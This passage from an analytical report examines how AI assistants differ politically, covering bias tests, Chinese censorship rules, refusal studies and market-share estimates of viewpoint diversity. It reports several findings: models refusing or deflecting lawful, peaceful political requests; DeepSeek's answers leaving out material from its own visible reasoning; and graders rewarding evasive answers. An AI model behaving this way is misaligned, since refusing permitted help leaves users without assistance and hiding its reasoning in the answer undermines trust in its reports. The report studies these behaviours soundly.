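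Safety policies overlap too. Developers that sell in the same countries face the same laws and the same bad publicity, and most train their models to refuse help with weapons or self-harm. In the dilemmas of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, models diverged where the rules were vague, which suggests that this agreement depends on clear rules.

### A common standard of neutrality

Developers have also begun to test their models for political bias against similar standards. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. A GPT-5 model scores each answer from 0 to 1, penalising it for dismissing or inflaming the user's view, stating a political opinion as the tested model's own, covering one side more fully than another, or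 refusing without good reason.

OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than its earlier ones, and that fewer than 0.01 per cent of real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. The second figure is a poor measure of bias in answers to political questions, because most conversations aren't about politics. Angry liberal questions led to more bias in the models' answers than angry conservative ones did.

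Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of requests, such as one for an essay favouring the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay favouring the Republicans'. A model scores well if it helps equally with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers to 1,350 such pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's two models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The gaps may partly reflect the set-up, since Gemini and GPT-5 ran without their companies' standing instructions, while the other four had theirs.

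Anthropic publishes the test for other developers to use and says that a shared standard would benefit the whole industry. It also trains Claude to be neutral by rewarding answers that match written character traits. One trait, for subjects such as abortion and gun control, reads "I don't think it's my place to offer an opinion". This resembles the example with a shared reward, except that the companies would converge on a way of handling political questions rather than on a policy.

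In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models should not favour, which is itself a political judgement. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into contracts and to ask sellers for documentation about their models.

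The order covers government purchases, but it may shape consumer products too, for the same reason that cautious business buyers do. Fortune (2025) presented Anthropic's test as a response to a political fight over "woke AI". But Anthropic says it has trained models on such traits since early 2024, so the order can't have started the company's work on neutrality.

### More views or the same reticence?

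For a user with only one assistant, a balanced answer can offer more views than a firm one, as Gemma's did on abortion. But if a debate has five serious positions and every assistant presents the same two, none presents the other three, and society as a whole may see fewer views. Whether that loss outweighs the gain to individual users depends on how many positions a "balanced" answer includes.

The companies define balance in their tests mainly by the two sides of American politics. OpenAI drew many of its topics from the platforms of the major US parties, and Anthropic says its test focuses on US political debate. An answer that gives the Democratic and Republican cases on housing could pass both tests without mentioning a tax on land values or large-scale public building. Someone in Vienna, where the city owns a great deal of housing, would expect a balanced answer to include public building.

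A single answer may not present even two sides. Anthropic's main score measures whether a model treats opposite requests alike, so a model can do well by writing a strong one-sided essay for each user. In the same test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 per cent of answers. That figure probably understates how often Claude does this when asked a plain question, because many of the requests were for persuasive essays or jokes, where users would not expect a counterargument.

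An answer can also sound neutral without helping the user. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a second marker, sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed even when one of them sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Grading this way would reward evasion. Similar standards have not yet made every product equally reticent, though. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Claude nearly always avoided taking a position, while GPT-5.5 rarely avoided it, although OpenAI's test counts expressing a personal political opinion as a fault.

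Developers argue that people want even-handed answers. Anthropic says that people want to feel that an assistant respects their views and isn't pushing an opinion, and that an assistant which argues better for one side fails to help users form their own judgement. OpenAI says people can use ChatGPT to learn only if they trust it to be objective. This is a serious argument. A company that used an assistant with hundreds of millions of users to promote its own politics would threaten open debate far more than one that left out a few minority positions. If most customers do want balance, companies that supply it are competing as they should, and their products will be alike because their customers want the same thing.

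Models grade both companies' tests, so neither test measures those wishes. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92 per cent of its even-handedness judgements, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on only 85 per cent. The company presents this as a sign that model graders are consistent. It also means that people differ more than the models do about what counts as fair, and a user whose position is missing from an answer may not find it balanced, even if it scores well.

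## Do Chinese and Western models offer two different viewpoints?

Tests show that Chinese and American assistants differ sharply on Chinese politics but much less on other subjects, even though the two governments have very different ideas about acceptable speech. American developers shape their assistants with customers, lawsuits and Washington politics in mind. Chinese developers also need a regulator's approval before they offer an assistant to the public.

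### What the Chinese rules require

China's main rules for generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe them as extending China's existing censorship system, which makes companies responsible for what appears on their services. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, providers of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before release. By November 2025, 611 services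 and 306 apps had completed this registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

To test a model under a 2024 technical standard, its provider writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't comply by blocking every question about China. The model has to give acceptable answers to many of them. A national standard with similar content took effect in November 2025.

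The regulator also checks services after release. Pan and Xu describe a campaign against the abuse of AI that ran from April to July 2025. The regulator reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters for politically sensitive content.

### Where the controls sit

Some of the filtering happens before a developer collects any text. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed much of the material about protests from the Chinese web. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) compared language tools trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with tools trained on the Chinese Wikipedia. One test headline reported that Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does. The Baidu-trained tool classed the headline as negative, while the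 Wikipedia-trained tool classed it as positive, matching the human label.

Western developers also train on Chinese text, so this kind of censorship can affect their models too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites research in which two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, sided with Beijing more often when the questions were in Chinese than when they were in English.

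Developers can also train a model to avoid certain subjects. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found signs of this in DeepSeek's reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They seldom refused outright, but on sensitive subjects their final answers often left out or reframed material from their reasoning. The gap was most noticeable when a question mentioned the Chinese government or calls to mobilise.

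Finally, companies can filter requests and answers in the hosted product, outside the model. Alibaba's service returns an error message when its content check rejects a request. In manual tests, Pan and Xu also saw services end and delete whole conversations.

### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each, on subjects including protests, dissidents, ethnic minorities and Taiwan. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time.

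Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was about 8 per cent, within the American range.

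Pan and Xu considered whether the models differed because Chinese developers had different data, customers or resources. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between the two groups was much smaller. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language of the question mattered less than the model's origin. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one that predated the 2023 rules. These results are consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but Pan and Xu caution that an observational study can't prove it. Their questions date from June 2023, and most of the models are now old.

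In September 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, published a more precise test of what triggers a refusal. They wrote requests in which an ordinary citizen asked for help with lawful, peaceful politics, and they varied three features:

- The citizen wanted either to organise other people, for example in a petition, strike or protest, or to research and write something alone.
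- She either supported or opposed a government policy.
- The policy was in China, in a foreign democracy or in an invented place.

These features make 12 combinations. The researchers applied each to 18 policies, such as pension reform and measures to stabilise house prices, which gave 216 requests. Only the names of the cities and the government changed from place to place. For example, a request about Nanjing and Tianjin was matched with one about Berlin and Munich and another about the fictional Maplewood and Cedarville. The researchers added 12 non-political requests, such as help with a charity book drive, to check for general caution. The table shows how often the main models refused the political requests in English.

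| Models | China (%) | Foreign democracy (%) | Invented place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6) | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Each request had a nearly identical counterpart, so general caution can't explain the Chinese models' 62-point gap between requests about China and requests about foreign democracies. Moonshot AI's Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the request was changed to Chinese cities, Kimi declined and pointed the user to official channels.

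The Chinese models also refused far more requests to organise others (60 per cent) than requests to write something alone (33 per cent). Refusals rose by about as much when the citizen supported the government, from 24 to 54 per cent. Political scientists found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. Organising for a non-political cause raised refusals by only 8 percentage points, but with just four Chinese models, the difference between political and non-political organising was not significant on the strictest test.

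The models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42 per cent of requests to criticise a policy without organising anyone. Three of the four could recognise the distinction when asked, classifying 95 per cent of such criticism as not mobilising. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to classify most of the requests to organise in China. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may block too much because leniency has worse consequences for them than strictness, and that safety training on related harms, or the training data, might also be responsible.

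### Refusing and deflecting

Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models deflected 23 per cent of the political requests made in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English. They counted an answer as a deflection if it gave some help but hedged or diluted it, and as a refusal if it gave no help, even if it politely referred the user to official channels.

Counting only refusals therefore understates how often the models withhold help in Chinese. In Chinese, the models refused requests about China only 18 percentage points more often than requests about foreign democracies. The gap was 32 points when deflections also counted as failures to help, still about half the gap in English. The gap could be smaller in Chinese because the models helped more with requests about China, or because they helped less with requests about other countries. The extra refusals for organising were about the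 same in both languages. The Chinese-language results are provisional because they rely on labels from two AI reviewers whose disagreements the researchers had not yet resolved.

Deflection may affect users more than refusal does. Users who get a refusal know that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but those who get a vague, polite page about petitioning through the proper channels may think they have their answer.

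### Claims critical of China

Tests with other kinds of request show that Chinese models differ widely from one another. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would write social media posts that spread state propaganda. To learn why some models declined, they also requested posts about 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and 50 factually grounded claims critical of China, such as that its army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. They worded the request for each claim in four ways, all in English. The table shows how often some of the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

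| Model | Uncontroversial claims (%) | Claims critical of China (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 |
| GLM 5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 83 |

The DeepSeek and Kimi models dropped 55 to 78 points on China-critical posts, far more than any Western model in the test. Some drop is normal, since an accusation against a government calls for more care than a sports fact. GLM 5.2, however, wrote China-critical posts more readily than GPT-5.6 Sol did, although GLM's maker is subject to the same Chinese rules as DeepSeek.

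The US government has run its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The announcement also quoted the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the tests served a political argument as well as a technical one.

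Later that year, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores can't be compared with the earlier ones. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI's 2026 work has focused on other matters. Its report on GLM-5.2 covers "capabilities, security, and safeguards", and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a test of capability.

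CAISI's results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues because the two tests measured different things. CAISI checked whether answers to questions followed the party's line. Liu's team asked for help with political activity, and found that a later Kimi model refused 85 per cent of English requests about politics in China. A model might give an English-speaking student a frank history of Tiananmen but refuse to help her organise a petition in Nanjing.

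### Differences beyond China

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, looked for wider differences. In late 2024 they asked 19 models from four regions to describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. To avoid asking the models directly about their opinions, they gave each description back to the model that had written it, in a new conversation, and asked how positively it portrayed the person. They labelled people by the causes they stood for, such as environmentalism or support for the Chinese state, and compared the models' average scores for each cause.

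When Chinese models answered in Chinese and American models in English, the American models were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. These are differences of viewpoint in the ordinary sense, since both groups answered and gave different accounts.

But across all the answers, the main division was between progressive pluralism and conservative nationalism, not between China and the West. When the researchers reduced the scores to two dimensions, this one explained 55 per cent of the variation. Answers in Western languages fell towards the progressive end, and the models made for Arabic speakers were at the other extreme. The second dimension, which ran from criticism of China to support for a world with several centres of power, explained only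 11 per cent.

Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate a developer's region from the languages its model learned. Each score also depends on both what the model wrote and how it judged its own text. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so the results describe only late 2024.

Other results show little or no difference. On the Swiss voter questionnaire described earlier, the developer's country did not predict a model's position. In the one-word tests, Chinese models and leading American ones were about equally conformist. DeepSeek's positions in the Swedish writing tasks also correlated closely with those of Claude and Gemini.

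These findings are compatible with those of Buyl's team, because Swiss policy questions and the names of trees rarely involve subjects that Chinese regulators care about. Suppose a questionnaire has 100 items, five of them about Chinese politics. If Chinese and American models agree on 92 per cent of the ordinary items and 20 per cent of the sensitive ones, their overall agreement is still about 88 per cent (0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 20). A test of only the sensitive items would give 20 per cent, which a newspaper could report as broad disagreement. Neither figure alone shows that the models agree on most topics and disagree sharply on a few.

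### Two blocs?

The differences are greatest on subjects that bear on the party's hold on power, such as protest, dissidents, Taiwan, Xinjiang and the leadership, and they shrink on subjects less related to it. Users can't always predict which questions will be affected. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, and it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that when DeepSeek was asked about lead poisoning in Shaanxi province, where parents had protested, it defended suppressing the protests and restricting press coverage on the grounds that this prevented needless panic.

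Only answers like the one about lead poisoning add a viewpoint, because readers learn how an official might defend the policy and can argue with the reasons. A refusal gives them no reasons to examine. Much of the measured difference between Chinese and Western models consists of refusals, so that difference adds less to pluralism than the percentages suggest.

Neither group is uniform. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Doubao refused 61 per cent of requests about foreign democracies, while the other three Chinese models refused 11 to 13 per cent. DeepSeek refused nearly every request about China, whether or not it involved organising, while Doubao and Qwen were far stricter with requests that did. Buyl's team found that Alibaba's Qwen took a more international outlook than Baidu's model, and attributes the difference to Baidu's focus on its home market.

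Among Western models, the same study found that Gemini was more favourable than its rivals to people associated with progressive causes, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Teuken, a model built in Germany to reflect European values, was an outlier when answering in French and Spanish.

Differences in overall strictness also depend heavily on which models a researcher picks. When Liu and colleagues asked models for help with abuses of power, such as rigging an election, Chinese models refused 89 per cent of the requests and American models refused 65 per cent. Among the American models, GPT-5.5 refused 90 per cent and Claude 88 per cent, but Gemini refused only 21 per cent. With Gemini and GPT-4o excluded, the Chinese models no longer showed extra caution about political requests compared with other harmful ones.

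### What Western models leave out

Western models also have gaps, including some about China. In the study by Liu and colleagues, most of the American models' refusals about China were responses to requests to organise opposition to a Chinese policy. The published figures imply that the four models refused about two thirds of these requests, all of which were lawful and peaceful. They refused none of the matching requests about foreign democracies. The models may be reacting to the danger a protester in China would face, but their refusals still leave that protester without help.

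Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages for *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They found refusals or selective omissions in models from every region, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience. The OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that major American models often refuse to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticise leaders of democracies. The entry is weak evidence because a machine wrote it.

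Western law and corporate caution also restrict what models say. Several European countries punish Holocaust denial, and companies worry about defamation suits. In 2024 Google limited which election questions Gemini would answer.

Western developers, however, set most of these limits themselves, and their limits differ. If Gemini declines a question about a candidate, a rival may answer it. Chinese companies all need approval from the same regulator, so their omissions are likely to overlap, and no domestic competitor can safely promote its model as covering what the others omit. GLM's results show that Chinese companies still have some leeway, at least in English. People in China can't easily turn to American products, because the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023.

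### Downloaded and retrained Chinese models

Chinese companies publish the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of many of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them independently. This avoids the hosted product's filters but not the tendencies the model learned in training.

In the tests by Quelle and colleagues, Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical requests to Kimi K3 before the model could answer. Had the model complied with all 55, its score would have risen from 24 to at most about 52 per cent, still far below its 88 per cent on uncontroversial claims, so the filter explains only part of the gap. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Naseh and colleagues found in 2025 that the restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 persisted across languages and passed to models distilled from it, so the company's online service could not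 be their only source either.

A company abroad that builds a product on such a model may therefore unknowingly pass the omissions on to its customers. Pan and Xu raise this risk, and Liu and colleagues add that it depends on how much of the restriction is in the weights, which they could not determine from their tests.

Distillation doesn't always carry the restrictions over. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked an open DeepSeek model about detention camps for Uyghurs. The model answered that there was no evidence the camps existed, but a model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The result probably depends on the student's starting point and on which of the teacher's answers it is trained on. Some well-known students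 of R1 began as Qwen models, which a Chinese developer had already trained. A student trained only on the teacher's mathematics is unlikely to pick up its political positions.

Developers can also deliberately retrain a model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained on questions about some 300 subjects censored in China. Such retraining replaces silence or official wording with answers closer to those of Western models. This helps users who want the history of Tiananmen, but it also makes the two groups of models more alike. Retraining from a list corrects only the omissions that someone thought to include, so it would probably miss less obvious subjects, such as travel advice about the Great Wall.

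## How many viewpoints does a user meet?

Chinese and Western assistants may differ sharply on Tiananmen, but a person who uses only ChatGPT reads one account of it. Usage figures and surveys give some idea of how many people use only one assistant.

### What the usage figures count

Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) gives the most recent shares of web visits, as estimated by Similarweb, a company that tracks web traffic. In October 2026 ChatGPT received 56.6 per cent of visits to the seven largest chatbot websites, Google's Gemini 24.7 per cent and Claude 11.7 per cent. DeepSeek had 3.5 per cent, Grok 1.9 per cent, and Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot under 1 per cent each.

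Other counts of the same market put ChatGPT's share between 46 and 81 per cent. The lowest figure is a share of users across apps and websites. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) put ChatGPT at 46.4 per cent at the end of May, Gemini at 27.7 and Claude at 10.3, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). The highest figure is a share of all visits to websites and apps. The marketing agency Graphite used Similarweb's data for July to September and put ChatGPT at 81.4 per cent, Claude at 6.8 and Gemini at 5, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026).

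Much of the gap comes from how often people return. ChatGPT's web visitors came back 12 times on average in September, compared with about 8.4 times for Gemini's and Claude's, so counting visitors instead of visits cuts its share among the seven websites to about 48 per cent. Including phone apps raises ChatGPT's share, because its app is heavily used and *AI Is Much Bigger*, an earlier Graphite study, attributes 83 per cent of all AI sessions in late 2025 to mobile apps.

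The estimates for apps also conflict. Fortune (2026) reported that the data company Apptopia estimated ChatGPT's share of the app market in January 2026 at 45.3 per cent, Gemini's at 25.2 and Grok's at 15.2. Grok is the most politically distinct of the Western assistants, so whether its share is nearer 2 per cent or 15 matters a good deal.

A survey avoids some of these problems by asking people directly. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) questioned 1,999 American users in June 2026 and identified each person's main assistant (the one that handled most of their tasks). The table gives the effective number described earlier (at q = 2) for all four counts, first treating the assistants as completely distinct, then assuming a similarity of 0.3 or 0.8 between every pair.

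| What is counted | ChatGPT (%) | Gemini (%) | Claude (%) | Effective number, wholly distinct | Every pair 0.3 similar | Every pair 0.8 similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, May 2026 | 46.4 | 27.7 | 10.3 | 3.1 to 3.3 | 1.9 to 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Web visits, October 2026 | 56.6 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Main assistant, US, June 2026 | 58.2 | 25.4 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Web and app visits, July to September 2026 | 81.4 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

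(The first row gives ranges because the other 15.6 per cent of users could be divided in several ways.)

The squared shares of web visits add up to 0.397, and 1/0.397 is 2.5, so the seven products are about as diverse as two and a half equally used ones, before allowing for how alike they are. If the similarity between any two products is 0.8, the sum becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.397, or 0.88, and the effective number of products falls to 1.1.

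The values 0.3 and 0.8 are illustrations, because researchers have no agreed figure for how similar assistants' opinions are, and the Swiss and Swedish tests described earlier used different scales. In the table, uncertainty about similarity matters more than uncertainty about which count of the market is right. If the similarity is 0.8, all four counts give between 1.07 and 1.16, so the choice of count hardly matters. If the similarity is 0.3, the answer ranges from 1.3 to 2.0.

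Some pairs of assistants are also more alike than others, and the most distinctive assistants have few users. If Grok and DeepSeek had nothing in common with the rest, while the other five still had a similarity of 0.8 with one another, the effective number based on October's web shares would rise only from 1.14 to 1.26.

### A year of falling concentration

ChatGPT's lead on the web used to be much larger. Its share was 86.6 per cent in January 2025, according to the trade site PPC Land. It dropped to about 76 per cent in February, when the newly launched DeepSeek briefly took 12 per cent of visits, and recovered to 79 per cent by May. Gemini and then Claude grew quickly over the following year, and ChatGPT's share fell to a low of 53.7 per cent in May 2026, then recovered slightly.

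By Momentic's monthly figures, the effective number rose from 1.6 in May 2025 to 2.6 in April 2026 and has since stayed at about 2.5. It rose because rivals grew while visits to ChatGPT's site stayed roughly flat. But if every pair has a similarity of 0.8, the effective number rises only from 1.08 to 1.14 over the same year.

A worldwide figure also averages over quite different countries. By the same calculation, the effective number is about 2.0 in Britain, 2.2 in the United States and 3.2 in Russia, the highest of the 19 countries with published shares. DeepSeek has 32 per cent of visits in Russia. The formula counts products, so the effective number can be high in a country whose government restricts debate. China is largely missing, because the list of seven leaves out Doubao, Ernie and Qwen. DeepSeek has 73 per cent of Chinese visits within the list, but Doubao is larger there.

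### How many assistants one person uses

Surveys, unlike market shares, show how many assistants each person uses. Most American users have at least tried several, but they rely on fewer. In Zou's survey, 86 per cent had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77 per cent had used Gemini, so at least 63 per cent had used both. The past-month figures for all eight assistants add up to an average of 2.9 per person. Zou also asked which assistant people mainly used for each of six kinds of task, such as coding, work and looking up information. On average, people named between 1.4 and 1.6 different assistants, depending on their age group. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43 per cent used different assistants for different kinds of task.

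Zou recruited respondents through an online panel, weighted them to resemble American AI users, and works for Profound, a company that sells tools for tracking brands in AI answers. Other estimates of multi-homing range from a fifth of users to nearly all of them:

- Apptopia's data, as reported by Fortune, show one in five AI users with more than one app. That misses anyone who uses one assistant's app and another's website.
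- Awan, Munaf and Noor, in *Beyond Benchmarks: How Users Evaluate AI Chat Assistants*, found that 82 per cent of their respondents had used at least two models in the past six months, and half had used three or more. They recruited mainly from technology forums on Reddit.
- *LLMartini* (2025) reports a figure of 93 per cent, from 383 people with an average age of 24.

Zou's sample is the closest to typical American users, and the enthusiasts in the other two surveys are probably at the upper end of the range.

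Visitors to chatbots other than ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude almost always visit at least one of those three as well, according to *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of Similarweb data by the OECD's AI team. An unusual assistant with 2 per cent of visits may therefore be a second source of views for most of its users. In Zou's survey, 20 per cent of respondents had used Grok in the past month, but fewer than 2 per cent used it as their main assistant.

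But people can use two assistants for different tasks and still get only one answer to each question. Claude is the main assistant for 33 per cent of Zou's coding users and for 7 per cent of users overall. Someone who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about housing gets one account of rent caps.

### Asking the same question twice

Zou reports which assistant people use for each kind of task, but not how often they ask two assistants the same question. The closest evidence is a very small study, *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which ten people kept diaries of their AI use for four days and then gave interviews. All ten were in their twenties and were recruited because they already used several models.

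All ten people had a main model and one or more secondary ones. Four of them checked answers in a second model when they needed reliable information. One pasted Claude's answer into ChatGPT and asked for its opinion, to provoke a debate. Another gave ChatGPT's output to Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, and then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct. This is a weak check, because a model asked only for support is unlikely to present the opposing case. Both people also gave the second model the first one's answer, so the two opinions weren't independent.

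The participants wanted to catch invented facts, and the study does not report anyone seeking a second view on a question of value. If so few people who regularly use several models cross-check answers, ordinary users presumably do so less.

Familiarity can also discourage switching. Four participants sometimes stayed with a model they knew because another would not know their background. One, a wildlife photographer, said that Gemini knew he was "crazy about birds" and that he could spend a whole day teaching Claude the same. The assistant that knows a user best may also be the most likely to follow her opinions, as GPT-5.5 did on abortion. Trust is also linked to use. In Zou's survey, 76 per cent of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of people who knew of it but didn't use it, though Zou can't tell whether use creates trust or trust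 leads to use.

The effective number can also be applied to one person who asks two assistants the same question. If she gives equal weight to two answers with similarity s, she has met 2/(1 + s) distinct answers, or about 1.5 when s is 0.3 and 1.1 when s is 0.8. If she asks a second assistant about only one question in ten, she averages between 1.01 and 1.05 distinct answers per question for those similarities. This calculation counts each answer as one viewpoint, although a single answer may set out several.

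### Defaults and shared models

Some products with different names run on the same models. According to Momentic, Copilot sends requests to models from OpenAI and Microsoft, and Perplexity sends them to models made by other companies. A user who checks ChatGPT's answer in Copilot may be asking another OpenAI model, or even the same one. Counting Copilot and Perplexity as part of ChatGPT lowers the effective number only from 2.5 to 2.4, because few people visit their websites. Website visits understate Copilot's reach, since most people use it inside Windows, Edge and Microsoft's office software.

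It is even harder to tell which model runs an employer's own tools. Fortune cites a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, in which Anthropic had about a third of the market for business use, OpenAI a quarter and Google a fifth. A worker who asks a company's internal assistant and then ChatGPT could easily get both answers from OpenAI without knowing it.

Conversely, one product can contain several models of different quality. A participant in the diary study by Pyo and colleagues used a fast, cheap version of Gemini for casual questions and kept the best model he could get for work, where mistakes wasted his time. If others do the same, those who don't work in politics will ask the weaker model their political questions.

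People see many AI answers by default, without choosing to. Google places AI Overviews, answers written by its own model, above ordinary search results. They appeared in at least 43 per cent of American searches according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), and in 62 per cent according to Graphite. AI Mode, a conversational version that users must switch to, grew quickly and then levelled off. Similarweb concludes that people accept AI more readily inside tools they already use than in new ones. Meta has built its assistant into apps that billions of people had already installed, including its messaging services.

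The chatbot shares exclude all these answers. OpenAI said in November 2026 that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that triggered a web search. If AI Overviews appear on 43 to 62 per cent of Google searches worldwide, as they do in America, Google shows two to three AI answers for each of those ChatGPT searches. Including them would make Google a far larger source of AI answers than Gemini's 24.7 per cent share suggests.

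Searching Google may be the most common way for a ChatGPT user to meet a second company's model. It adds less variety for a Gemini user, because Google supplies both answers. But people seldom make a default assistant their main one. Among Zou's respondents, 35 per cent had used Copilot in the past month and 4 per cent relied on it most. For Meta's assistant, the figures were 21 per cent and under 1 per cent.

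### News outlets and the sources behind an answer

Most news readers also have a favourite outlet, but they come across others more easily. In a 2011 study of American news consumption online, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that many people used several outlets, and that visitors to strongly conservative sites were more likely than the average online reader to have visited the New York Times. Because many outlets cover the same event, a person who reads two will often see two accounts of it without planning to, whereas someone who uses two assistants has to ask both the same question.

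An assistant could make up for this by sending its users to varied sources. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, examined browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. Only 5.4 per cent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1 per cent of Google searches. A session can contain many questions, so the gap per question is probably wider. Over the ten months, 74 per cent of households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it, against 10 per cent for Google. Some of the gap is harmless, because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that need no source, such as drafting letters or fixing code.

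ChatGPT also rarely links to sources. Similarweb found that it gave citations in response to 6.8 per cent of American prompts in May 2026, up from 1.6 per cent eleven months earlier. The rate was about 23 per cent for travel, where people compare specific options, and under 4 per cent for professional services, where they tend to want general advice. Policy questions are probably more like requests for general advice.

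The clicks that ChatGPT users did make were spread over more websites than those of Google users. The concentration index used by Shi, Gu and Zhu, a version of the sum of squared shares, was 0.0055 for ChatGPT and 0.0191 for Google. Inverting these values gives the equivalent of clicks spread evenly over about 180 sites for ChatGPT and about 50 for Google. Compared with Google, ChatGPT sent a much smaller share of its clicks to social media and larger shares to reference and academic sites.

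Individual households did not see this greater variety. Among those that followed at least ten links from each service in a week, clicks from ChatGPT were more concentrated than clicks from Google, with an average index of 0.13 against 0.08. Different households apparently visited different specialist sites, so the total looked varied even though each household's own reading was not. The data also cover only clicks, and an answer may draw on sources that nobody opens. If many answers rely on the same few websites, those websites influence every reader, including the large majority who never follow a link.

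## Which kinds of diversity keep beliefs open to revision?

Comparing five assistants doesn't help a person catch a mistake if all five learned it from the same page. Variety helps only if at least one answer contains something that could change the person's mind. To study which kinds of variety do this, researchers have trained small language models on one another's text and built mathematical models of people who learn from machines or from each other.

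### Small models that train on one another's text

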